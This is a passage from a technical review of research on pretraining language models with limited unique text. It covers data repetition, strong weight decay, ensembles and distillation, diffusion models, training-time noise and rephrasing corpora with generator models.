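|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5–6 | Small rise in loss at four passes |
| Code | 4–5 | Loss rises |
| Wikipedia | 3–4 | Loss rises sharply beyond two passes |
| Medical text | 3–4 | Loss rises |

The four-epoch rule therefore holds approximately for mathematics but not for Wikipedia. Repeating a source mostly hurt performance on that source. When Li and colleagues varied the number of passes over the mathematics data from one to four, loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed.

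Sources with lower loss tolerated more passes, with a correlation of −0.94. Li and colleagues think this is because less noisy text can take more passes before overfitting outweighs further learning. That is plausible for mathematics, where each step often follows from the one before, whereas an encyclopedia is full of names and dates that a reader can't deduce. But the correlation comes from only four sources.

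Chai and Xiong found what looks like the opposite, that repetition hurt lower-entropy sources more. A source has low entropy when a few tokens account for much of its text. They trained a small model on each of seven sources separately. After 16 epochs, loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while loss on books had not risen. Their model saw only about three unique tokens per parameter and no other text, whereas Li and colleagues mixed code with plenty of fresh web pages. Chai and Xiong also measured how far loss rises after its minimum, while Li and colleagues measured where the minimum is.

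How many times a source can usefully be repeated also depends on the learning-rate schedule. Li and colleagues found that loss began to rise after fewer passes when they lowered the learning rate earlier in training. Their main runs kept it constant after a short warm-up, which was the setting most favourable to repetition, so developers who lower it may have to use fewer passes. They recommend testing each source on a small model with the same number of tokens per parameter as the full-size model, because the best number of passes rose only slightly with model size. The size of the repeated set probably matters too, since Sedova and colleagues repeated a small set of Wikipedia text 35 times with good results. Li and colleagues found no effect of set size, but in their runs the unique specialist text was always between 2.5% and 10% of the training tokens.

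### Texts with the same meaning

Removing exact copies from a corpus still leaves translations, paraphrases and many accounts of the same event. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether these count as repeats may depend on the model. The researchers calculated gradients for 1,000 web texts and for altered versions of them, including translations into Chinese, French and German. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. In stronger models they were clearly more alike, so the model learned less that was new from the second text.

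Larger corpora also contain more near-duplicates. The researchers converted 192 million documents into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how close each was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about 1 million documents, the distance shrank at a steady rate as the sample grew, but above 10 million it shrank much faster.

They estimate the combined effect with a simple formula. Suppose a model reads n documents that express K distinct meanings, and ρ is the similarity between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning. The number of effectively independent documents is then about

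n/(1 + ρn/K)

For example, if 10 billion documents express 1 billion meanings, they count as 5 billion documents when ρ is 0.1 but only 1.7 billion when ρ is 0.5. As n grows, this count levels off at K/ρ. The unique tokens in a corpus would therefore be less useful to a more capable model, and estimates of the stock of text would be too high if they excluded only near-identical pages.

Nobody has measured how much this matters in training. Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats instead, because their models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, were too small to recognise texts with the same meaning. Larger models lost more when the number of unique documents was fixed, as earlier studies of exact repetition had already found. A translation also contains vocabulary and grammar that a model can't learn from the original, so treating the translation as an exact copy gives an upper limit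 on the harm.

### Repeating the best text or admitting worse text

A strict quality filter leaves less text, which the developer must repeat more often. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared this repetition with using fresh text of lower quality. According to Sedova and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues concluded that the benefit of filtering depends on the compute budget. A short run can train on just the best text without much repetition, but a long one soon uses it up.

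Sedova and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked web pages by quality and mixed the best of them with unfiltered text. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, filtering to roughly the top 5% worked best, and after that the top 10% did better. At 30 billion tokens, loss on high-quality text was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, so even if it made up just a tenth of the mixture, the model would have seen it about 115 times.

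Developers can repeat the best pages most and the next best less, instead of choosing a single cut-off. Liu and colleagues used their law to find the best mixture for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. That mixture drew 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of pages and 49% from the next 15%, which works out at about ten passes over the best pages and three over the next band. It beat the four other mixtures they trained. In a separate comparison with an 850-million-parameter model, about 16 passes over the top 5% gave a worse final loss than about ten, although the two runs had looked alike early in training.

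The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, also repeated better pages more often. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this worked better than keeping only the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of pages and repeating them all equally, from 1.1 to 11.1 times depending on the cutoff. But repetition is worthwhile only when good text is scarce. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that when a developer needed only billions of tokens from a pool of trillions, the best method was to take the highest-quality documents and repeat none of them.

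### Why fine-tuning rewards repetition

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of the answers they want. For reasoning models, these examples include long worked solutions, which are expensive to produce and check. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of such examples, repeated many times, worked better than a large set seen once.

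Every model trained for the same number of steps and was tested on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 38% after 128 passes over 400. Most of the gain came within the first 16 passes. Accuracy stopped improving once the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples. Too many passes sometimes lowered accuracy. The smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128.

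Much of the improvement seems to come from models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Olmo3-7B's accuracy a little more than doubled while the share of finished answers rose almost fourfold, so the increase in finished answers alone could account for the gain. Training on worked solutions with wrong final answers also helped the model about as much as training on correct ones. Both findings fit the researchers' suggestion that fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model already has, but they do not establish the cause.

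Pretraining must first supply those abilities, which requires a wide range of text. Even in fine-tuning, new examples could still help when the data was repeated. With 16 passes over each set, increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26% to 36% when a strong model had written the solutions, but hardly changed it when a much weaker model had written them.

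The measure of success differs too. As the number of passes increased, test accuracy improved, but loss on held-out worked solutions rose substantially. Pretraining studies value repeated tokens by their effect on held-out loss, so by that measure the extra passes would count as harmful.

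## Training methods that extract more from each token

The value of repeated text also depends on how a developer trains on it. Most of the experiments so far used settings suited to a single pass over fresh text. When a model trains on the same text ten or twenty times, other settings work better, and some methods that would waste compute if fresh text were plentiful become worthwhile.

Several of these methods are older than large language models. Kim and colleagues point out that many earlier benchmarks had small, fixed datasets, and that the best models on one of them, Penn Treebank, used strong regularization and averaged the predictions of several networks. They applied these methods to modern pretraining and measured how much text each one saves.

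### The loss floor at fixed data

Kim and colleagues fix the corpus and compare training methods by their loss floors, the lowest loss each method can approach on that corpus with unlimited compute. Comparing methods at equal compute can't show which one uses scarce text best, because a method that leads on a small budget may stop improving sooner.

Nobody can train an infinitely large model, so the floor has to come from extrapolation. The researchers train models of several sizes on the same text and fit the curve

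L(N) = F + a/N^b

As N grows, the last term approaches zero and the loss approaches its floor, F. F is higher than the constant E in the Chinchilla formula because E is the limit for unlimited text as well as unlimited model size. The method works only if the loss keeps falling as the model grows, which does not happen with ordinary training settings.

Most of the experiments used 200 million unique tokens from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. For the standard recipe, Kim and colleagues kept weight decay at its usual value of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. The best loss was 3.75 nats. Larger models did worse, with a higher loss at 1.4 billion parameters than at 600 million. Because loss did not keep falling as models grew, the standard recipe's results can't be extrapolated to estimate a limit on loss for ever-larger models.

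### Weight decay 30 times the usual value

In AdamW, the optimiser used here, weight decay shrinks every parameter at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.01% per step, so a parameter that receives no other updates would halve in about 6,900 steps. With a weight decay of 3.2, it would halve in about 220. Nearly every step reinforces patterns that recur throughout the corpus, while a memorised passage is reinforced only once per epoch and fades in between. This is a plausible reason why strong weight decay favours general patterns, although the experiments don't test it directly.

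The best weight decay rose with model size, from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2 at 600 million and 1.4 billion. It also doubled the best number of epochs at every size, from 8 to 16 for the two smaller models and from 4 to 8 for the two larger ones. With these settings the loss fell steadily as models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is the parameter count in billions. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's 0.34, so loss approaches its floor quickly as models grow, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model is within about 0.04 nats of it. The result depends on tuning each model size separately. When the researchers used the 150-million-parameter model's weight decay for every size, larger models were no longer reliably better.

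A curve with three free constants will fit four points closely even if it is wrong, so Kim and colleagues trained two more models, with 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, to test its predictions. The errors were 0.005 and 0.008 nats. According to the formula, the 3.2-billion-parameter model should be only about 0.015 nats above the floor, so the estimated floor can't be far off unless the curve changes shape. Refitting with other random seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02 nats.

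They also trained one sparse model with 300 million active parameters and eight experts per layer, two of which handle each token. It reached a loss of 3.577, compared with 3.587 for a dense model with 300 million parameters. Xue and colleagues had found that sparse models overfit badly on repeated text, but this tuned sparse model did no worse than the dense one. It trained for 8 epochs instead of 16, though, so it may still tolerate less repetition.

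### Averaging many models

Compute can also be used to train several models on the same text. Kim and colleagues trained K models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text, then combined them into an ensemble by averaging their logits, the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. Varying only the starting parameters or only the order gave most of the benefit.

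With 300 million parameters per model, the loss fell towards 3.34 nats as the number of models, K, grew, and the gap to that limit shrank roughly as 1/K. Three such models, with 900 million parameters in total, already beat the 3.43 floor for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues explain this with a theory from Allen-Zhu and Li. Text often contains several clues to the same prediction, and a single network tends to learn one that works well enough. Independently trained networks learn different clues, so averaging their outputs combines them.

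The best settings for ensemble members differ from those for a model used alone. Longer training with less weight decay lowered the ensemble's loss limit from 3.34 to 3.27 nats, even though each model overfit slightly. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that averaging reduces the damage from overfitting. The researchers then used twice the epochs and half the weight decay for ensemble members of every size.

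Kim and colleagues extrapolated twice to combine both methods. For each of four model sizes, they trained ensembles of up to five members and estimated the loss with unlimited members. They then fitted a curve through the four estimates and extended it to unlimited model size, which gave a floor of 3.17 nats. Errors in the first extrapolation carry over into the second, and the tests with other seeds and fewer members did not cover this combined procedure. They describe the floors as rough estimates.

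### Converting loss into tokens saved

A drop from 3.75 to 3.17 nats means little until it is expressed in text. Kim and colleagues tuned the standard recipe separately for 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion unique tokens and fitted

L = E + A/U^α

Data efficiency is the factor by which U would have to grow for the standard recipe to reach the new method's loss. Solving the formula for it gives

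data efficiency = ((L_standard − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/α)

E is about 1.9 nats and α is about 0.235, so the outer exponent is about 4.3. Removing about a third of the loss above E is therefore worth roughly five times as much text. The table applies the formula to 200 million tokens. Figures marked "about" come from the formula with these rounded constants, and the others are published values.

| Method | Loss | Data efficiency | Basis |
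|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, one model with 1.4B parameters | about 3.46 | 2.09 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 | Extrapolated once |
| Unlimited number of models with 300M parameters | 3.27 | about 3.6 | Extrapolated once |
| Five models with 1.4B parameters | about 3.26 | 3.75 | Measured |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 | Extrapolated twice |

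The measured 3.75-fold gain is the strongest evidence that training methods can replace a large amount of text. The standard recipe would need about 750 million tokens to match those five models, an amount within the range the researchers tested.

The five models also did better on three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday physics, averaging 64.4% against 55.3% for the best standard model. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by held-out loss and ran these tests only at the end. When they later added four more tests, the advantage was about 7 percentage points.

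But training an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models for 16 epochs takes about 1.3×10^20 FLOP, nearly 50 times as much as training the standard 600-million-parameter model and about 11,000 times as much as a single pass at the Chinchilla ratio. At inference, all five models also have to run for every token.

### Whether the multiplier holds for trillions of tokens

If two methods follow the same formula with the same E and α but different values of A, the worse method needs (A₁/A₂)^(1/α) times as much text as the better one. This multiplier does not depend on the corpus size U, so a value measured on 200 million tokens would also hold for 20 trillion.

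Kim and colleagues fitted the formula to the standard recipe, to strong weight decay and to the combined method, using the same four corpus sizes for each. The exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the values of E were between 1.89 and 1.96. In theory, E should also be the same for each, because any sound method with unlimited text and compute should predict text as well as possible. Kim and colleagues tentatively conclude that the advantage would persist on larger corpora.

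That evidence is weak for corpora of trillions of tokens. Each curve is fitted to four points covering an eightfold range, and 20 trillion tokens is 12,500 times the largest of them. If the true exponents differed by just 0.01, a multiplier of 5.17 at 200 million tokens could become anything from about 3.2 to 8.5 at 20 trillion. The uncertainty in E matters even more. By the same formula, the combined method's advantage would shrink from 0.58 nats to about 0.04, which is less than the 0.07 spread in the fitted values of E, so the fits can't rule out that the advantage disappears.

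The multiplier also assumes that compute grows with the amount of text. Each of the five models in the ensemble has 7 parameters per unique token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. Keeping 7 parameters per token with 20 trillion unique tokens would take five models of 140 trillion parameters each and about 10^30 FLOP, more than 10,000 times the 10^26 FLOP that bounds most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A developer with ten times the usual compute would get a smaller gain, but a loss floor can't show how much smaller.

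### Putting the gain into one small model

An ensemble takes too much compute to run for most purposes, but a single model can learn from it through distillation. Kim and colleagues used eight models of 300 million parameters to generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. Training made 16 passes over the real text and used nine generated tokens for each real one, for a total of 33 billion tokens. The new model reached a loss of 3.36 nats, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the real text alone. Distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the compute needed to run it, and the new model's loss was below the 3.43 floor for single models of any size.

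Distillation also works with a single teacher of the same size, which is more surprising. A 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 generated text to train new models of the same design. A model trained on equal amounts of real and generated text reached a loss of 3.44, while one trained on the same number of tokens of generated text alone reached only 4.07. The teacher learned from the same corpus, so its text can't contain facts about language that the corpus lacks. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory suggests that the student combines what it learns for itself with what the teacher learned, as a small ensemble would.

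Developers can therefore use more compute in training without making the finished model expensive to run. Some of the benefit of synthetic text may come from regularization, since even text from an equally small model helps when mixed with the original text.

### Continued training on mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tested their methods on an existing model. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, on about 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in the MegaMath-Web-Pro collection. They compared average scores on three mathematics tests.

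| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.3 |
| 4B tokens, one pass, original settings | 30.6 |
| 4B tokens, one pass, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4B tokens, four passes, smaller batches | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of four such models | 40.4 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6 |
| All 73B tokens, one pass, original batch size | 39.2 |

The ensemble of eight scored higher than the model trained on the whole collection of 73 billion tokens, and from this the researchers calculate a data efficiency of 17.5. That figure overstates the gain from repetition and ensembles, because the ensemble also used smaller batches and the full-collection model did not. Smaller batches mean more frequent updates, and alone they raised the score by 3.9 points with no extra text or passes. With smaller batches, the full-collection model might well have scored higher than the ensemble.

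The compute comparison is more favourable here than in training from scratch. Four models that each made four passes over 4 billion tokens scored higher than one model that made a single pass over 73 billion, and they processed slightly fewer tokens in total. Averaging the parameters of the eight models, instead of their predictions, produced a single model that scored 41.3 and takes no more compute to run than one of the eight. This works because the models all started from the same trained network. When Kim and colleagues averaged the parameters of models trained from scratch, the resulting model performed close to random guessing.

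Strong weight decay did not help in this setting, possibly because continued training was short or because the starting parameters already held useful knowledge that decay would erase.

### The price of strong weight decay

A loss floor doesn't measure how a method performs when compute is limited. To measure this, Lovelace and colleagues repeated their whole grid of runs with weight decay raised from 0.1 to 1.0 and all other settings unchanged. The constant P in their one-parameter overfitting penalty fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.0071. R* in the effective-data law rose from 7.8 to 14, which shows the same effect.

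In a single epoch, strong weight decay made models worse at every compute budget. Based on the fitted constants, it raises the loss by about 0.14 nats for a model with 250 million parameters trained once on 5 billion fresh tokens. With the usual weight decay, the same model would reach that higher loss on less than half as much text. The cause is probably faster forgetting. At the researchers' peak learning rate, an update loses half its effect after about 230 million tokens unless later text reinforces it, so much of what the model learned early in a long single pass has faded by the end.

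Strong weight decay therefore starts to help above a certain level of compute. The penalty law predicts that this crossover occurs at 3.2×10^18 FLOP on 250 million unique tokens and at about 10^19 FLOP on 500 million. Lovelace and colleagues then trained the configuration that the law predicted would be best for each setting. The table gives each model's perplexity.

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
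|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3×10^18 | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250M | 5×10^18 | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250M | 1×10^19 | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500M | 1×10^19 | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500M | 3×10^19 | 18.16 | 16.63 |

Strong weight decay and the usual setting give similar losses near each predicted crossover, but very different losses beyond it. In training on 250 million tokens, a model of 1 billion parameters had made six passes over the data at 10^19 FLOP. At that point, extra compute was still lowering the loss with strong weight decay but was already raising it with the usual setting.

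Both crossovers come at well over 100 times the compute of a single Chinchilla-style pass over the same text. If that ratio held for 20 trillion tokens, the crossover would be above 10^28 FLOP. A moderate increase in weight decay should help at lower compute. Lovelace and colleagues also tried values of 0.5 and 3.0, and found that the best value rises gradually as compute increases and text becomes scarcer. However, they fitted their law separately for each value, so it can't yet be used to choose one in between.

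### Diffusion language models

A more radical option is to change what the model predicts. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Such a model has to solve the same prediction problems on its tenth pass over a document as on its first. A masked diffusion model is given new problems on each pass, because training picks a random masking rate between 0 and 100% each time, hides that share of the tokens, and has the model predict them from the visible tokens on either side. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

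Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 million, 50 million or 100 million unique tokens of C4, with up to 800 passes over the data. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The two kinds had the same architecture and training settings, and differed only in the prediction task and which tokens the model could use for each prediction.

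After a single pass over 100 million tokens, at the model size suited to one pass, the diffusion model's loss was 10.65 nats, barely below the 10.82 expected from guessing uniformly among all the tokens in its vocabulary. The autoregressive model reached 7.07. With many passes, the diffusion model overtook it. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 nats after 500 epochs with no sign of overfitting, compared with 3.71 after 50 epochs for the best autoregressive model.

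Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the value of repeated data by fitting the effective-data law to diffusion and autoregressive models, which gave an R* of about 500 for diffusion and 31 for autoregressive models. Their summary compares 500 with the 15 reported by Muennighoff and colleagues, but 31 is the fairer comparison because it comes from the same text and settings. Training for 100 epochs is worth about 91 epochs of fresh text if R* is 500, and about 31 epochs if R* is 31.

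These numbers describe how slowly repeats lose value relative to a fresh token in the same kind of model. They do not mean that a diffusion model gets 16 times as much from a corpus. It learns far less from each pass, and earlier single-epoch comparisons found that it needs up to 16 times the compute to match an autoregressive model. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that this is because an autoregressive model can specialize in one order of prediction and learns from every token, whereas a diffusion model learns only from the hidden ones. If loss fell with data as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model's final advantage of 0.16 nats would be worth about 1.5 times as much text. This conversion is rough because the corpus and tokens differ.

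The compute at which diffusion overtakes rises steeply with the amount of unique text:

C = 192·U^2.174

For 100 million tokens, the size of the filtered Basque corpus, this is about 5×10^19 FLOP, or about 16,000 times the compute of a single Chinchilla-style pass. For 20 trillion tokens it is about 10^31 FLOP, far beyond any run a developer could attempt. A budget of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 80 billion tokens, close to the size of MegaMath-Web-Pro. If the formula holds that far outside its range, diffusion models would suit small languages and specialist collections, while autoregressive models would remain better for general web text.

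The researchers trained a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters for 130 epochs on 500 million tokens. It beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine language tasks, most clearly on science questions, where it scored 79% against 68%. The diffusion model was still improving when they stopped training. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also from 2025, likewise found that diffusion models resist overfitting on repeated text much better than autoregressive ones.

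In their comparison, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the autoregressive models with a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found to be far too low for heavy repetition. In Kim and colleagues' own experiments, raising it lowered the loss by about 0.3 nats, nearly twice the advantage of diffusion. The diffusion models might also gain from tuning, since both kinds used settings that other researchers had developed for autoregressive training. Until someone tunes both on the same corpus, the comparison shows only that diffusion beats a weakly regularized autoregressive model.

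### Noise and reordering in ordinary models

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether seeing each text in many forms, as diffusion models do, would help an autoregressive model. Attention dropout, which randomly cuts some of the model's links to earlier tokens, did not lower the loss, and neither did hiding some input tokens completely. Training on several shuffled orders of the same text lowered the loss, and with 16 orders an autoregressive model came close to the diffusion model. The researchers conclude that diffusion's advantage comes mainly from learning to predict tokens in many different orders.

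*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, by Chen and colleagues (2026), reports much better results from noise. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of web text and altered the text only during training, so the finished model works like any other. The table gives the lowest held-out loss for each type of alteration.

| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
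|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with a mask | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Show half the texts backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move a middle section to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Sometimes predict up to five tokens ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| 5% random tokens, backwards texts and predicting ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random tokens may work better than masks because the model has to use context to detect which tokens are wrong, whereas a mask marks the corrupted position. Predicting further ahead helped only when the model still predicted the next token most of the time (about 64% in the successful version). When all five prediction distances were equally likely, the loss was no better than without predicting ahead.

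Some changes interfered with each other. Combining 15% random tokens with predicting ahead gave a loss of 3.995 nats, worse than either alone, presumably because a distant token is hard to predict from a corrupted context. Lowering the share of random tokens to 5% and adding backwards texts produced the best result. After a final reduction in the learning rate, the combined method reached 3.792 nats, against 4.000 for ordinary training. By the same rough conversion as before, that improvement is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as much text, but it required about four times as many passes.

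Chen and colleagues tested seven altered models on language tasks, and all seven had a higher average score than the unaltered model, by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. This evidence is thin because most of the 2.3-point gain came from a single test, COPA, and six of the seven models did worse than the unaltered one on PIQA.

It isn't clear why masking helped in these experiments but not in Prabhudesai and colleagues'. One group replaced each hidden token with a special token, while the other blocked attention to it. The two groups also used different text and model sizes.

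Chai and Xiong tested a gentler kind of noise that leaves the text intact. A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time, by merging characters into progressively larger pieces. Their method skips some merges at random, so the same word can be split into different tokens on different passes. In models with 45 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one epoch and 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and 0.154 after sixteen. Going from 4 to 16 epochs still raised the loss, by 0.054 with the noise and 0.218 without it.

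Like strong weight decay, varying the tokens therefore slows learning on fresh text but helps once memorization becomes the larger problem. Turning the variation off for the last 20% of training helped in runs of up to four epochs and hurt at sixteen, so a developer has to choose the schedule to match the number of passes.

The gains from weight decay, noise and distillation probably overlap, so multiplying their data efficiencies together would overstate how much text a developer could save by using all three. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues combined strong weight decay with noise. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, while the best value for a model of that size in Kim and colleagues' experiments was 0.8. Kim and colleagues' settings suggest that one form of regularization reduces the need for another. The best weight decay for a 300-million-parameter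 model was 1.6 when it trained on real text alone and 0.1 when it also trained on a teacher's text.

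## Rephrasing a fixed corpus into new training text

Adding random tokens to a text makes it harder to memorise, but also less like real language. Rephrasing changes a document's wording but keeps its meaning. One language model, the generator, rewrites the documents, and another, the student, trains on both the originals and the rewrites.

A developer sends each document to the generator with a prompt that sets the output format. Common formats are questions and answers, an encyclopedia article, a table and a step-by-step tutorial. The generator picks its words partly at random, so it can turn one document into many versions. A filter then removes failed outputs, such as text that breaks off or strays from the source, and the developer mixes the rest with the original text.

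Suppose that a gardener's blog contains the line "heron back AGAIN, 3rd yr running, stood by pond 40 min, got 2 goldfish, netting goes up tmrw". A generator might produce these versions:

| Format | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia style | A heron visited the garden pond for the third year in a row. It stood there for 40 minutes and caught two goldfish. |
| Question and answer | How many goldfish did the heron catch? It caught two. |
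| Table | Length of visit: 40 minutes. Fish lost: 2. Planned defence: netting. |
| Tutorial | To protect goldfish from a heron, put netting over the pond. |

A student model can memorise the exact wording of the original line, but to predict the rephrased versions too, it has to learn something they all have in common.

### Speed-ups over ordinary web text

For early synthetic corpora, such as those behind Microsoft's Phi models, large models wrote textbook-like material from scratch. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, which sells data curation, describes a 2024 proposal by Maini and colleagues to have smaller models rewrite existing web pages instead. Their method made pretraining more than three times as fast.

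In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested rephrasing more widely, training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters (excluding embeddings) on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same held-out loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least in longer training runs. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone.

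These multiples do not measure how much a developer can get out of a fixed corpus, because the web text in the comparison was plentiful. It was also unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewriting messy pages as clear prose partly cleans them, so a developer who already trains on filtered text should expect a smaller gain. The benefit also looked smaller for larger models than for longer training.

DatologyAI's headline result has a similar problem. An 8-billion-parameter model that drew 40% of its tokens from the company's rephrased text needed 23 billion tokens to match the benchmark accuracy of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus, which is a 7.7-fold speed-up. But the company had rephrased a high-quality subset of a different corpus, so some of the gain comes from better source text.

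A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* controls for this by starting from the same 10 billion tokens of good web text. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens in total.

| Training text | Average accuracy on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| 10B tokens, seen twice | 45.5% |
| 20B different tokens | 46.2% |
| 10B tokens plus summaries of them | 46.7% |
| 10B tokens plus the company's rewrites | 50.4% |

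By this measure, rewriting the text once was worth more than doubling the supply of fresh text. But the measure is test accuracy, and many of the rewrites are questions and answers, so they may have taught the student how to handle tests as well as how to predict text.

### Formats, generators and sources

The most systematic comparison of rephrasing methods comes from Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. They rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens of filtered web text at a time, mixed the result half and half with the original text, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student model on 21 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on 12 tests when a 1-billion-parameter model did the rewriting.

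| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The filtered web text alone | 11.82 |
| With summaries | 13.01 |
| With encyclopedia-style rewrites | 13.14 |
| DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus they tested | 13.77 |
| With tutorials | 14.30 |
| With lists of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| With tables | 14.83 |
| With mathematical word problems | 15.31 |

All the formats shown here improved on the source text, but plain rewriting did not match a better web corpus. The more heavily restructured formats did, though their gains were uneven. In one experiment with a stronger generator, tables raised the score on SQuAD v2, a reading test, by 18.7 points over DCLM but lowered the HellaSwag score from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn that text formatted like the tests is not necessarily better training data.

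Large generators brought little benefit. With Google's Gemma 3 models as generators, the student scored 13.80 when the generator had 270 million parameters, 15.31 at 1 billion and 14.76 at 27 billion. A 6.2-billion-parameter student also gained almost nothing from generators above 1 billion. Kang and colleagues, who measured held-out loss, found a higher threshold. In their tests, a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but increasing the size to 70 billion brought no further improvement.

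The generator's model family mattered more than its size. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 16.55 across the four restructured formats, while five other families of similar size scored between 14.49 and 15.54. SmolLM2 scored higher even though, when asked for a mathematical problem with a solution, it gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, compared with 100% for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Its openings varied widely, however, while more than three-quarters of Qwen 3's outputs opened with the same word. The researchers conclude that variety matters more than following the format exactly.

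Rewriting can also recover text that quality filters discard. A student model trained half on good web text and half on rewritten low-quality pages scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for good text alone. Filters discard 60% to 90% of deduplicated web text, so rewriting the discarded pages could add more usable text than rewriting the good pages again.

The studies disagree about how much rephrased text to use. Kang and colleagues recommend about 30%, although their finest search tried 20% and 50% and nothing in between. Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores at 60% to 80%. One reason may be that they used different measures, since a model tested on predicting ordinary web text needs more of that text in training than a model tested on answering questions. The supply of original text also matters, because a rephrased token replaces a fresh one when fresh text is plentiful, but only another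 repeat when it is scarce.

### What 32 rewrites of every document are worth

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested rephrasing on a fixed corpus. They reused the setup from their 2025 work on training methods, with 200 million tokens of DCLM and a 300-million-parameter student. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. For each number of rewrites, they tuned the learning rate, the weight decay, the number of passes and the share of synthetic text.

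The best model trained on the original text alone reached a held-out loss of 3.55 nats. With 32 rewrites per document, the loss fell to 3.41, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to help much. This is a data efficiency of 1.48, which means the tuned baseline would have needed about 96 million more tokens of real text to reach the same loss. The rewrites total about 3.7 billion tokens, so on average each rewritten token was worth less than 3% of an additional real token.

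Training on rewrites still benefited from original text. In a smaller test with two rewrites per document, adding a separate stream of original text lowered the loss from 3.521 to 3.456. With 32 rewrites per document, the best run made 16 passes over the original text and took three-quarters of its tokens from a stream containing both rewrites and originals.

Ordinary rephrasing shuffles the rewrites, so the student never learns which ones belong together. Kim and colleagues also tried combining everything derived from one document into a single long text, which they call a megadocument. They did this in two ways:

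| Method, with 32 generated texts per document | Data efficiency |
|---|---|
| Separate rewrites, shuffled | 1.48 |
| Rewrites joined end to end, with the original last | 1.64 |
| Original document with generated explanations inserted | 1.80 |

To make the inserted explanations, the generator is given the text before and after a point and writes reasoning that leads from one to the other. This method, rather than joining rewrites, produced the highest figure. When rewrites are joined, placing the original last works slightly better than placing it first. The researchers suspect that a model learns more from reconstructing a detailed document from looser versions than from the reverse.

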